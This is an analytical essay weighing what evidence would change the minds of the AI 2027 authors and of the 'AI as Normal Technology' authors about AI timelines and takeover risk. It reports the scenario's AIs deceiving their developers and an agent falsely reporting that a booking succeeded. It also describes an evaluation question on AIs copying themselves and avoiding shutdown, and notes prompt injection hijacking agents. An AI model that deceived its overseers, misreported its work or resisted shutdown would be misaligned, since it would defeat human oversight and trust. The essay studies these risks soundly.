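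A good scenario still includes some surprises. Lifland gave the example of a drastic event with a 3% chance of happening each month. It has a 52% chance of happening at least once in two years, but a writer who always picks the likelier outcome for each month would leave it out.

The early part of AI 2027 is much less controversial than the rest. Until the end of 2026, it mainly describes AI getting better at coding and companies building bigger data centers. People who reject the intelligence explosion could expect most of that too, so if these predictions come true, that does little to show which side is right. A pace of 75% is useful evidence about when coding might be automated, if that happens the way the authors imagine, but it is much weaker evidence that superintelligence will follow a year later.

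### What people at the AI companies expect

In April 2026 the AI Futures Project team noted that some company researchers whom they respect still expected automated AI research sooner than they did. In a footnote to their update, the team reasoned that if no employee expected an AC by 2029, that would be "a pretty good reason" to doubt that one was coming so soon. Since some researchers do expect one by then, the team concluded that this must be at least slight evidence for it.

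Bayes' rule supports this, but the evidence is very weak. Leading AI companies have large staffs, and many employees presumably joined because they think powerful AI is close. Even if AC were decades away, someone on staff would almost certainly expect it by 2029.

An example with invented numbers shows how little finding one employee who expects AC by 2029 should change a forecast. Suppose the forecast starts at 50%, and the chance that at least one employee expects AC by then is 99.9% if it is really coming and 99% if it isn't. Finding such an employee raises the forecast to 50.2%. Finding none would lower it to 9%, but that will almost never happen. If 1,000 researchers each had a 1% chance of holding the view, independently of one another, the chance that none held it would be about 1 in 23,000. Opinions inside a company aren't independent, so the true chance would be higher, but hiring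 lowers it again, and Lifland thought that Anthropic's research staff had perhaps been tripling.

The main text of the update contains better evidence than the footnote. The researchers the team respects had not walked back their predictions as time passed, and were instead "doubling down". They could easily have walked them back, so this is some evidence of rapid progress. It is weaker evidence if the same people would have doubled down even if progress were slow, and there are reasons to think many would. Their reputations, and often the value of their shares, depend on rapid progress, and the AI 2027 team chose whose opinions to respect. The team didn't rely heavily on this evidence, and noted that many other researchers have longer timelines.

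Employees see unreleased models, but this gives them only a small advantage in predicting something three years away. Lifland and Jurkovic estimate that internal models lead public ones by a median of 1.2 months, with an 80% interval from about a week to six months. A more informative condition would be based on the share of researchers who expect AC by a fixed date, measured by asking the same people every six months. A fall from 40% to 20% is plausible, and the authors would find it hard to dismiss.

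### What would lower the probability of takeover

The conditions so far are all about timing. They don't include any evidence that would make the authors think AIs are less likely to take over once they are capable enough.

Lifland told AXRP that he is "generally confused" about the chance that alignment goes well. The scenario's AIs turn out misaligned largely because that was the team's median view going in, and the closest the team came to an alignment forecast was a supplement listing the goals that AIs might have. When Filan suggested that the team had nothing for alignment like its takeoff forecast, with trackable inputs, Lifland described only a very simple version he had been working on. In that version, the chance of success depends on how much computing power a company devotes to alignment, relative to what it would use if it pursued capabilities at full speed, and on how well its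 leaders and alignment team make decisions.

In such a model, more spending on alignment and better decisions should lower the probability of takeover. But Lifland didn't think the model would be very useful without a way to estimate how likely a given training process is to produce misaligned goals, which nobody has. He would begin with the range of goals that the process could plausibly produce, and then ask how strongly developers can select among them by changing the training, testing the AI and correcting bad behavior they catch. Results on any of these questions might one day serve as update conditions, but so far nobody has attached numbers to them.

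The story also suggests some possible tests. Its AIs first become sycophantic, telling people what sounds good, then acquire unwanted drives that developers notice but fail to remove, and finally deceive their developers on purpose. If AIs close to automating coding showed none of this under serious testing, that ought to count against the story. But an AI that is good at deception might look just like an aligned one. A clean result would therefore be informative only alongside an estimate of how often the tests would catch a misaligned AI, which the scenario doesn't include.

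Slower progress could lower the risk indirectly. Lifland thinks the time until coding automation is correlated with the time from there to superintelligence, since both depend on how much progress AI companies get from their inputs. If automated coding takes until the late 2030s, he should also expect a slower takeoff, which leaves more time to notice and fix problems. But Kokotajlo points out that more computing power will have accumulated by then, which could make takeoff faster. Political change might help more. The team tried to write an ending in which the world slows down for long enough to be confident about alignment, but could not find one that seemed realistic. A working agreement between the United States and China that slowed development by years rather than months would make such an ending realistic, though none of the authors has said how much it would change their estimate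 of the risk.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have even less reason to change their minds because of news about timelines. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, because those methods don't let developers choose the goals the AI ends up with. The claim is conditional on someone building superintelligence, and the argument would be just as strong if that happened in 2060 instead of 2030.

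A new method that let developers inspect and set an AI's goals would be very good news and should greatly lower anyone's overall probability of extinction, but it would not refute the claim either, because the claim covers only methods like today's. Evidence directly against the claim would have to show that current training gives AIs the intended goals and that those goals survive as the AIs become much more capable. Yudkowsky and Soares don't accept good behavior in today's systems as proof of this, because they expect the decisive failure to come only when an AI is too powerful for people to correct.

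They may be right about that, but it leaves very little to check before someone builds a superintelligence. I found no published statement in which either of them names an observation that would make them less confident, other than people building one and surviving it. By Bayes' rule, anyone who treats an AI deceiving its developers as evidence for the book's thesis must also treat honest behavior under the same test as at least slight evidence against it.

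## What the normal-technology authors said would change their minds

Narayanan and Kapoor have named about a dozen observations that would count against their view. They set deadlines for few of these and never say how much any of them would change their view. The observations also differ in whether they would damage the economic argument or the safety argument.

### Strong AGI and recursive self-improvement

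The normal-technology authors set their firmest condition in an essay they wrote with the AI 2027 authors for Asterisk. They accept that "the normal technology view has failed and/or is no longer useful" if anyone develops and deploys strong AGI within a decade. Because the condition specifies an event and a deadline of about 2035, they would find it hard to explain the result away.

Narayanan and Kapoor would still have some grounds for keeping their view. In AI 2027, the leading company uses its best AIs for its own research before the public can use them, and Narayanan and Kapoor haven't said whether that would count as deployment. They also think their framework might survive a more gradual route to strong AGI, presumably one that takes longer than a decade. And in September 2025 they wrote in AI as Normal Technology that people won't necessarily know whether a company has built AGI,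 even after the fact. The joint essay's demanding definition of strong AGI makes this less of a problem, because many people would notice an AI that met it.

By then, though, the answer would be of little use. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) might come sooner. In a footnote to the same September post, the two authors conceded that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that "it is more likely that we're wrong if RSI is achieved".

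This is compatible with their claim that outside bottlenecks would limit RSI, because someone can expect a thesis to hold even if an event happens and still become less confident in it once the event does happen. In an invented example, a person is 90% sure of the thesis, and gives RSI a 5% chance of arriving within ten years if the thesis is right and a 30% chance if it is wrong. If RSI arrives in that time, their confidence should fall to 60%. Narayanan and Kapoor haven't published their estimates of either chance, so nobody can tell how much RSI should lower their confidence.

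They didn't define RSI in the footnote either. Narayanan came closer to a definition in September 2026, when he commented on a chart of how much of its own research Anthropic had automated. He separated six things that people often conflate: delegating tasks to AI, automating tasks, automating a whole process, faster progress, RSI and an intelligence explosion. Even if AI did 100% of the tasks in most cognitive jobs, he expected no sudden break, because people would still do the work between tasks, which nobody can specify well enough to hand over. He used "full RSI" only for a closed loop, and said human control over AI could break down at that point.

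So figures for the share of code or research that AI produces don't meet the condition, however high they go. This distinction now matters in practice because *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of a recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI help, with substantial uncertainty. Narayanan's version is clearer than the footnote, but by the time the loop closes and he has reason to doubt the thesis, people may already have lost some of the control that, according to the thesis, they can keep.

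### Forecasting and persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor's April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute contains two predictions that researchers can test before strong AGI exists. They predicted that AI won't "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

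Their reason is that both tasks have a high "irreducible error", meaning error that nobody can remove because the events themselves are partly random, and that people already perform close to that limit. Here is an invented example. Suppose the most anyone could know about a set of elections is that the favorite wins 80% of the time. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast and the result, counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0, so a lower score is better. Someone who always says 80% gets an average of

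0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16

and no person or machine can do better. An overconfident team that always says 90% gets

0.8 × 0.1² + 0.2 × 0.9² = 0.17

A perfect AI would beat this team by 0.01, and it is unclear whether that would refute the prediction. The authors admitted that they hadn't decided how much to allow for well-known but minor human weaknesses. Their own example of such a weakness was poor calibration, which accounts for the AI's entire lead here, so they and a critic could fairly disagree about whether the result is a draw or a win for AI.

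Narayanan and Kapoor explained in September 2025 that the limit of human forecasting isn't a fixed number, because better polling, better training and even AI-enabled research on forecasting would raise human performance. That is reasonable, but a team that consults the AI it is competing against will never fall far behind it. To pass the clairvoyance test, the prediction would need to specify the permitted tools, a margin of victory and a date.

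The words "against their own self-interest" exclude most existing research on persuasion. Narayanan and Kapoor criticized *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* because some of its tests required no sacrifice from the subjects, and others required only a small one, such as giving up a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do voluntarily. A result showing that AI changes opinions or raises donations better than people do would therefore not test the prediction. Researchers can hardly run an experiment that would, because they would have to talk people into doing themselves real harm. The evidence may have to come from fraud cases instead, which don't provide a controlled comparison between AI and human persuaders.

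If either prediction failed, that would mostly weaken the safety argument. The authors think people can control AI partly because AI won't be much more capable than people using AI, and they say control is even easier if fears of superhuman persuasion prove unfounded. An AI that forecast elections very well would barely weaken their point about how long factories took to reorganize around electric motors.

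### Why GPT-5 should have moved nobody

Interest in the normal-technology essay surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor thought this was strange. They told their new sympathizers that neither a weak release nor a breakthrough the next day would be a reason to change one's mind about the essay.

This follows from a thesis about diffusion rather than capability. Suppose an industry needs an AI capability that will arrive in 2035, and will then take 30 years to reorganize around it. If a breakthrough delivers the capability in 2028 instead, the industry will finish reorganizing in 2058 rather than 2065. The reorganization still takes 30 years, and the thesis is about that duration.

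Narayanan and Kapoor went slightly too far, though. Many readers are choosing between their view and AI 2027, and AI 2027 depends on rapid gains in capability, while the normal-technology view is compatible with fast or slow ones. Suppose the chance of a breakthrough is 80% if AI 2027 is right and 50% if the normal-technology view is right. A reader who starts with even odds should then move to 62% for AI 2027 after a breakthrough, and to 29% if none comes. Narayanan and Kapoor make a better argument when they say that one update to one product is very little evidence about the trajectory of AI.

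They would rather look at how people use the technology. Almost a year after OpenAI put "thinking" models in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users turned to one on any given day. GPT-5 greatly raised that share by choosing the model automatically, which the authors regard as a success in product design. Their original essay named the adoption rate of new applications as a key metric, because adoption could become so rapid that regulators would act too late. This implies that rapid adoption would change their minds, but a large number of users wouldn't be enough. They pointed out that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Rapid, heavy use in work where mistakes have serious consequences would count against their view.

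### What Narayanan told Cotra

Most of the other conditions come from an April 2025 debate in Asterisk. Ajeya Cotra, then a senior advisor at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, repeatedly asked Narayanan what would change his mind. Their subject was his claim that the outside world puts a speed limit on AI, because an AI often has to learn a job inside real organizations doing real work. Cotra suspected that AI companies might avoid much of this by training on games, code and simulations, where data is cheap, and relying on the skills to carry over. The table gives the answers from Cotra and Narayanan, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*

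| Observation | Narayanan's answer |
|---|---|
| Skills carry over from games to open-ended tasks, or developers build truly convincing simulations | "very much a point against the speed limit thesis" |
| A small team builds an agent that can reliably shop or plan a wedding, but too slowly and expensively to sell | "super convincing" |
| AI learns a real-world skill mostly in a laboratory, such as driving, or interviewing a client and drafting a legal complaint | The most convincing kind of experiment |
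| In 2025 or 2026, a general assistant that can send emails and book flights works well without special setup | A big shift that would significantly change his evaluation |
| AI companies let AI act as team leaders, handle procurement and move large sums of money | Really strong evidence that would change many of his views |
| Cyberattackers gain on defenders as AI improves | There is probably a level of capability at which to consider braking |
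| Better reasoning makes up for a poor grasp of context | Would shift his views |

The first four rows test whether AI can skip learning on the job, and they show which breakthroughs should matter to Narayanan after all. A model that learned to handle legal clients in a simulator would remove part of the speed limit, but record benchmark scores would not. He would accept a slow, expensive agent as evidence because he doesn't expect cost to remain a barrier for long. But he thinks developers can't make an agent reliable simply by using more computing power.

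Only the assistant has a deadline, which Cotra supplied. Her standard was that it work well enough for Narayanan to want to use it. He said people had expected such agents within a week of GPT-4's release, but then ran into half a dozen barriers, including unreliability, cost and hidden instructions that hijack an agent. If developers overcame all of these within a year or two, even for one application, he would want to know how.

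The condition about AI companies comes closest to Cotra's fear that they will use AI mainly to speed up AI research, so that the rest of the world sees little until very late. Narayanan named a discovery inside a company that would change his mind, even though he had just predicted that effects outside the companies would be gradual "no matter what happens inside AI companies", which, taken literally, rules out any such discovery. Outsiders can't easily observe this. Cotra introduced it as something they would see if they had a crystal ball, and both called for more transparency.

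His toy test for the last row was to play rock-paper-scissors with each new model, letting it throw first and winning every time. When he asked one why he was so good, it suggested that he could read robot minds. Its answer didn't account for the fact that players normally throw at the same moment but take turns in a chat. He doubted that better reasoning would fix this sort of mistake.

The condition about cyberattacks is part of the safety argument. Narayanan wanted regular contests between automated attackers and defenders, like the Cyber Grand Challenge that the American defense research agency DARPA ended in 2016, so that researchers could track the balance between the two. In May 2026 he and Kapoor wrote in AI as Normal Technology that their argument about misuse depends on this balance. They also wrote that an attacker doesn't have to go through the slow process of organizational adoption,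 so slow diffusion offers no protection here.

Cotra also got him to say what could change his policy advice. If a randomized trial showed that AI could guide ordinary high-school students through making smallpox, he could accept some version of a pause in AI development, provided the pause would keep the capability from attackers. He would still prefer to screen the materials attackers need.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard as an early warning

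Narayanan assumes there will be some warning before dangerous capabilities emerge. He told Cotra that if no warning came, the most likely reason would be that people hadn't measured enough of the right things. He could use that answer to explain away almost any surprise, unless he also tries to do the measuring.

He and Kapoor have tried to do this with their Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which began as a system for running benchmarks on AI agents, which are AIs that carry out tasks over many steps. In September 2025 they planned to turn it into a warning system that would detect when agents had crossed the capability thresholds needed for transformative effects in different fields. They also hoped it could help measure progress toward RSI.

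For example, until agents can prepare tax returns reliably, both camps expect accountants to go on working much as before. The camps disagree about what happens after that. If accounting firms reorganize within two years of agents reaching that threshold, Narayanan and Kapoor will have been wrong about the barriers outside the technology. If the change is still patchy after fifteen years, they look right. Reaching the threshold wouldn't by itself be evidence against them, since they call such thresholds necessary but not always sufficient for impact.

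The normal-technology authors didn't say how long the effect should take to arrive after agents cross a threshold. They say diffusion in general takes "decades", so seeing most of the effect within five years should count as a clear failure. They could make the test much stronger by publishing a minimum delay for each field before agents cross the threshold.

The measurement has also turned out to be harder than it looks from a leaderboard. In *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor list a February 2026 paper on quantifying the gap between what agents can do and how reliably they do it, and an April project called CRUX for evaluating AI on long, messy tasks. By May they considered it effectively impossible to benchmark the longest tasks, partly because of the cost. They favor open-world evaluations, in which researchers often give an agent a single long task in realistic conditions and describe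 what it did. These probably reveal more about real work than benchmark scores do, but deciding whether a threshold has been met would then depend on someone's judgement of a few case studies.

### Could anything refute the thesis?

Critics who call the normal-technology thesis unfalsifiable can quote Narayanan and Kapoor themselves. In September 2025 the two wrote that many readers find the thesis "almost tautological" and that they consider it a very weak claim. They said its core is a causal account of how technology affects society, rather than any specific effect. They refused to describe 2035 or 2045 because, they argued, such scenarios are meaningful only within the rival worldview. They also said their view is as much a prescription as a prediction, and that human choices could lead to radically different futures, including the one in AI 2027. If that scenario came true, they could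 in principle reply that people had failed to follow the prescription.

The word "normal" adds to the problem. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* objects to it because Narayanan expects AI to automate a growing share of what people do at work, and a reader could easily call that future highly abnormal.

The charge is fair against the causal account alone, since hardly anyone denies that a capability has to pass through products, users and institutions before it changes an economy. But Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that these steps are slow and that better AI can't do much to shorten them, which could prove false. Narayanan told Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, that the big effects would take "decades, not months or years". In the joint essay, he and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AIs at many jobs for at least the next 50 years. These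 forecasts are loose, but they would plainly be wrong if AI did nearly every job better than people by 2040.

The normal-technology authors expect that if they are wrong, they will be wrong about the whole thesis. That makes the thesis easier to refute in one respect, because if its parts support one another, a clear failure of one should reduce confidence in the rest. The economic and safety arguments can still be separable if it is the failure of their shared premises that would undermine the whole thesis, especially the premise that superintelligence is incoherent or impossible. Strong AGI within a decade would threaten those premises, while losing a forecasting tournament would undermine only part of the safety case.

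Narayanan told Cotra that forecasters who insist on clear yes-or-no questions end up asking very narrow ones, which is a serious objection to demanding precise tests. He would rather collect many indicators, ask what each worldview predicts for them, and use human judgement to decide which fits better. This would be a real test only if both sides chose the indicators and the judges in advance. Otherwise each side can judge in its own favor, and the April 2025 essay predicted that evidence was unlikely to settle the differences between worldviews.

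### Alexander's objections

Scott Alexander answered Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the AI 2027 team in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. His main disagreement was about recursive self-improvement. The team expected AI to enter a self-improvement loop within 2 to 10 years and come out capable enough to make the essay's claims about what AI can't do irrelevant. He was surprised that Narayanan and Kapoor treated this as a side issue. Their preference for a "gradual increase" in automated research didn't reassure him, because an exponential curve is also gradual and can still become dangerously steep.

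He also disputed the speed limits themselves. Self-driving cars needed two decades of feedback from real roads, but teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so he concluded that the delay came from how inefficiently current AI learns from data. He saw no reason to assume that AI would stay that inefficient, or that its efficiency would stop at the human level. He made the same argument about forecasting. An observer in 1980 would have wrongly taken professional pundits for the limit of human skill, and an observer in 2010 would have made the same mistake about individual superforecasters, the small group of unusually accurate forecasters whom Tetlock identified.

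Alexander complained that he couldn't get the two authors to commit to a probability of transformative AI by any date. By his own account, he was only guessing when he inferred from their comparison with industrialization and electrification that they had 50 to 100 years in mind.

Narayanan and Kapoor declined to answer point by point because they thought he had misidentified their cruxes, the questions their disagreement depends on. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) was a crux for him but not for them. On forecasting, they said he had read a claim about biology into an essay that explicitly rejects such a claim. They agree that human performance keeps rising, and think it rises because people acquire better tools, including AI. They predict that AI alone won't far outperform people who have such tools.

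They are at least partly right about forecasting. Alexander's history of broken records shows that people keep improving, but it doesn't show whether AI will surpass them. The essay did say that human performance is near the limit, though, so Alexander had some reason to dispute that claim. Their reply on RSI is weaker because of the footnote. If achieving RSI makes it more likely that they are wrong, it is evidence about their thesis, even if they wouldn't start the argument there.

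The two sides also disagreed about how far AI has already spread. Alexander cited a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI adoption among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Narayanan and Kapoor cited an American Medical Association survey in which the share of doctors asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% to 12%. They complained that each side was becoming more certain as evidence accumulated. A condition about the speed of diffusion won't settle much between the two sides until they agree on what to count.

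Alexander's most useful point was that slow adopters may not matter. In AI 2027 the important users are the AI companies, the government and the military, and a hospital that takes 20 years to approve an AI tool does nothing to slow an AI company that uses its own models the day they are ready. Cotra had made a very similar case to Narayanan a few months earlier, and he agreed that widespread deference to AI inside the companies would substantially change his views. Such deference may be a better crux than recursive self-improvement, because Narayanan has accepted it as one and, if the companies allowed it, outsiders could check for it long before AIs were improving themselves without human help.

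## What both sides expected in common, and the search for tests that separate them

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, held a closed workshop on how far AI could automate AI research. Thomas Larsen of the AI 2027 team and Sayash Kapoor attended and tried to find a near-term event they strongly disagreed about. To their surprise, they couldn't. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher who had joined the search, later drafted a statement of what the two camps agreed on, and Asterisk published it that November as their joint essay.

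A reader can only learn which camp is right from events that the camps predict differently. There may be few of those before 2030, even though the camps disagree greatly about the long run.

### The shared forecast

The joint essay contains several expectations with dates.

| Date | What both camps expected | How firmly |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 or 2028 | A single AI system beats the best human experts on every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, without special tuning for each test | Possible |
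| Start of 2029 | Nobody has built strong AGI | Probable, though the AI 2027 authors agreed "only barely" |
| Early 2029 | The world looks much as it did in 2025, and people still do most jobs | Probable |
| Early 2029 | AIs can't independently discover new science | No hedge |
| End of 2029 | AIs still can't reliably do simple errands, such as booking a flight to Paris on an ordinary website | None of the authors would be very surprised |

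The first and last rows are only claims about what could happen, so no result would refute them. The authors claimed more firmly that most existing benchmarks would saturate within a few years, meaning that AI would match or beat human experts on them. They called it "possible" that the full list would saturate by 2028, including Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and perhaps even the third version of ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles meant to test general intelligence.

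The flight example compares AI with a travel agent. An agent might choose an inconvenient departure time but wouldn't send you to London by accident. An AI might get lost on the website, fail to book anything and then report that it had succeeded. Both camps thought these rare but spectacular errors would be hard to eliminate, even in systems that do well on average.

The two sides had different reasons for expecting no strong AGI before 2029. Narayanan and Kapoor thought it was a long way off. AI 2027 presented its arrival in 2027 as plausible, but the median forecasts at the time were 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2033 for Larsen and 2035 for Lifland.

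### Why agreement makes a poor test

Suppose a reader gives each view a 50% chance of being right. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that the benchmarks have an 80% chance of saturating by the end of 2028 if the AI 2027 view is right, and a 75% chance if the normal-technology view is right. The ratio of these probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, is about 1.07, and it determines how far saturation should move the reader. The reader would learn little from either outcome. The reader's probability for the AI 2027 view should rise from 50% to 52% if the benchmarks saturate, and fall to 44% if they don't.

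Many people will probably treat benchmark saturation as a victory for AI 2027, but Narayanan and Kapoor predicted high scores too. They think the benchmarks have poor construct validity, meaning that a score doesn't measure the ability people take it to measure. For example, an AI could be superhuman at SWE-bench, which consists of fixing reported problems in real software, and still be unable to replace a software engineer. The AI 2027 authors accept that there is a gap between scores and useful work, but they think it is smaller, and they regard some benchmarks, such as RE-Bench, as important evidence about how close AI research is to automation. The two camps do disagree about how quickly companies will hand over the work once AIs have beaten the tests, so the speed of that handover would be better evidence of which camp is right.

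Two people can also agree that an event is unlikely and still disagree a lot about how unlikely it is. Suppose the AI 2027 view gives strong AGI a 30% chance of arriving before 2029 and the normal-technology view gives it 1%. Both sides would say "probably not", but if it did arrive, a reader who had considered the two views equally likely would become 97% confident in AI 2027. If it didn't, their confidence would fall only to 41%. This shared expectation is therefore a good test, though it will most likely turn out the way both sides expect, and we will learn little from it.

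The flight to Paris could also become a good test, given enough time. In a footnote, the AI 2027 team said that AI developers would plausibly fix such failures within five years and probably within ten, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected it to take much longer. If AIs still sometimes book the wrong city at the end of 2029, that will be consistent with both views. If they still do it at the end of 2035, that will count against the AI 2027 team's prediction, but by then it will be much too late for anyone deciding whether to prepare for the AI 2027 scenario.

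### The shared forecast in late 2026

None of these dates has arrived yet, so it is too early to score the forecast. A record score on one benchmark would not satisfy the benchmark claim, because it requires one system to beat the best people on the whole list. Anyone checking the claim should report what software each company put around its model, since a model with tools built for one test isn't the untuned system the authors described.

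The claim about science is the hardest for both camps to defend. AI 2027 later forecast a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027, which could presumably discover new things. Mathematics is a more immediate problem for both camps, because an AI can write a proof without waiting for laboratory experiments.

An AI-written proof that nobody has checked is only a claim. A proof assistant, a program that verifies every logical step, can rule out gaps in the reasoning, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. Mathematicians also have to judge whether the result is new and important.

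Even a correct and important proof might not refute the forecast, because Narayanan and Kapoor didn't define "independently" or say whether mathematics counts as science. They could reasonably call the AI a tool if people chose the problem, ran many attempts and picked the one that worked. That defense would be much weaker if the AI chose the problem itself and people only checked the answer.

If AI clearly passes this test before 2029, both camps will have been wrong, but probably not equally wrong. Strong AGI would be able to discover new science, so anyone who gave it a 30% chance of arriving by then must have given AI at least a 30% chance of discovering new science. Narayanan and Kapoor gave no probability, but they had much less reason to expect either. The result would therefore favor AI 2027, even though both camps had signed the same prediction.

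### What the workshop found

Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), who organized the CSET workshop, reported in *When AI Builds AI* that participants with strong views mostly fell into two groups. One group expected rapid progress to superintelligence, and the other expected slower progress that would level off while people were still better at some important things. They cited *AI 2027* as an example of the first position and *AI as Normal Technology* as an example of the second.

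Each group could explain away the other's evidence. When AI has trouble using a mouse and keyboard, someone who expects slow progress concludes that it lacks general intelligence, while someone who expects fast progress blames clumsy software that developers will soon replace. When AI takes over more research tasks, the person who expects fast progress sees the start of an acceleration. The person who expects slow progress replies that these tasks were the ones that are easy to describe and check, so AI is only getting to the hard part sooner.

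They could also agree on every current measurement and still expect different futures. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, shows why. If AI does a share *a* of research work *k* times as fast as people do, and the rest goes at the old speed, then the whole process speeds up by

1 / ((1 − a) + a/k)

If AI does half the work ten times as fast, research goes 1.8 times as fast. If it did that half instantly, research would still go only twice as fast, because people would have to do the other half. Some participants expected AI's share of the work to stop growing at such a point, while others expected it to keep growing. If AI did 90% of the work at the same tenfold speed, research would go 5.3 times as fast. But both groups would predict 1.8 when AI does half the work, so measuring 1.8 can't settle which group is right.

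Toner and colleagues described two more possibilities. AI might automate nearly all research, but each round of improvement might yield too little for progress to keep accelerating. Or the work might expand, with researchers repeatedly finding that progress requires some new contribution that AI can't yet make. People would then remain central even if progress became very fast. The CSET team adapted its charts of this second possibility and the Amdahl's law case from ones Kapoor had drawn in September 2025.

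### How much can near-term questions settle?

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues had already measured how far near-term events could narrow a related dispute. In April and May 2023 they recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI risk and 11 skeptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended many of the concerned participants. The central question was whether, by 2100, AI would cause an existential catastrophe, which the researchers defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

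This was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find evidence that would change their minds. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued on a forum and held one-on-one video calls every two weeks, in which each had to summarize the other's view. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas for informative questions, nearly all about events by 2030. The researchers turned the best ideas into 33 questions for participants to forecast in ten minutes each, then allotted about an hour each for four questions.

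For every question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if the event happened. The researchers worked out the probability of a catastrophe if the event didn't happen, and used these numbers to calculate two scores. The "value of information" measures how much one person expects to learn from the answer. The "value of discrimination" measures how much closer two people expect their catastrophe forecasts to be once they both know the answer.

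One of the study's invented examples illustrates an excellent question. Alice gives a catastrophe a 1% chance and Bob gives it 40%. They agree that it is 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030, and very unlikely otherwise, but Alice gives that growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. Once they know whether the growth happened, they will almost agree about the catastrophe, because they already agree about what the growth would mean. Benchmark saturation is nearly the opposite case. Both camps expect it but disagree about what it would mean.

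None of the real questions came close to this. The table shows how some of them would change the disagreement between the median pair of opponents.

| Event by 2030 | Median chance: concerned | Median chance: skeptics | Expected effect on the disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 5.4% smaller |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% | 10% | Almost none |
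| The study's question on AI coding | 65% | 70% | 1.0% larger |
| AI solves novel math problems | 10% | 20% | 1.6% larger |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 3% | 10.3% larger |

The question in the first row was the best that Rosenberg and colleagues found for bringing opponents together. In the median pair, the concerned participant started at 22.9% and the skeptic at 0.2%, a gap of 22.7 points. If evaluators found the dangerous abilities, the concerned participant's forecast would rise to 30.5% and the skeptic's would barely move, so the gap would widen to about 30 points. If they didn't, the concerned participant's forecast would fall to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to about 19 points. Both thought the second result more likely, so on average they expected the gap to shrink, but only by about one point. Rosenberg and colleagues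 put the expected gap at 21.48 points, while multiplying out their rounded probabilities gives about 21.7.

One reason skeptics in particular expected to learn so little is that a low forecast mathematically limits how much someone can expect to change it. Someone who gives a catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't think there is more than a 10% chance that they will later put it at 1%, because those cases alone would bring the average of their possible later forecasts above 0.1%. They can still name a dramatic event that would change their mind, but they have to think it unlikely. For example, the median skeptic would raise their forecast to 1.3% if AIs killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030, but gave those events only about a 0.25% chance.

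After eight weeks, the skeptics' median forecast had moved from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned participants' from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed this to growing government and public attention to AI risk. The groups could summarize each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main reason they still disagreed.

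These results don't transfer directly to the dispute over AI 2027. The participants were forecasting the chance of a catastrophe, and both groups already gave powerful AI about a 90% chance of arriving by 2100. A question about AI coding may be nearly useless for resolving a disagreement about catastrophe and still be very informative about when an Automated Coder will arrive. The sample was also small, and the researchers tested questions one at a time, so several events together might have changed people's forecasts much more.

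The study also gives a reason to be careful with update conditions of any kind, because people may be sincere about what would change their minds and still be wrong, even about whether it would raise or lower their forecasts. Concerned participants often said that particular AI policies would barely change their forecasts, yet a few then lowered their forecasts substantially because of policy attention. When asked how likely catastrophe would be if AIs killed people in two separate events, the concerned group gave a median of 37% with ten minutes to think, which was above their starting forecast, and 17% with an hour, which was below it.

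The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* invites readers to propose better questions. It also leaves open how much to trust a group's forecast for 2100 if its forecasts for 2030 prove right.

### The promised metrics

The joint essay ended by saying that the two sides were still working together on metrics to distinguish their two futures in advance. The list of indicators that Toner and colleagues published two months later is separate from those metrics, since it came from the July workshop, before the announcement. But Larsen co-wrote the report and Kapoor contributed to the discussion, so the list shows what people from both camps had been considering.

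Many of the indicators measure how much AI research is already automated, such as how companies divide their spending between staff and computing power. As in the Amdahl's law example, both sides could predict the same numbers for years. It would be more useful to track whether human researchers keep having to take on new kinds of work as AI takes over the old ones. If they do, that supports the idea that the work expands. If the remaining human work keeps shrinking and progress speeds up, AI 2027 looks closer to the truth.

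Another useful measure would be how many examples an AI needs to learn a job outside AI research. Some workshop participants thought it obvious that an AI good enough to automate AI research would quickly master other fields. Others thought it would need a lot of new data and slow trial and error in each one. Researchers could test this by giving successive models the same unfamiliar job, preferably a messy one like those Narayanan and Kapoor's CRUX project tries to evaluate, and recording how much practice each model needs. For a real test, both camps would have to publish their predictions for the next model before anyone ran it.

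## Why the AI 2027 authors moved their dates later in 2025

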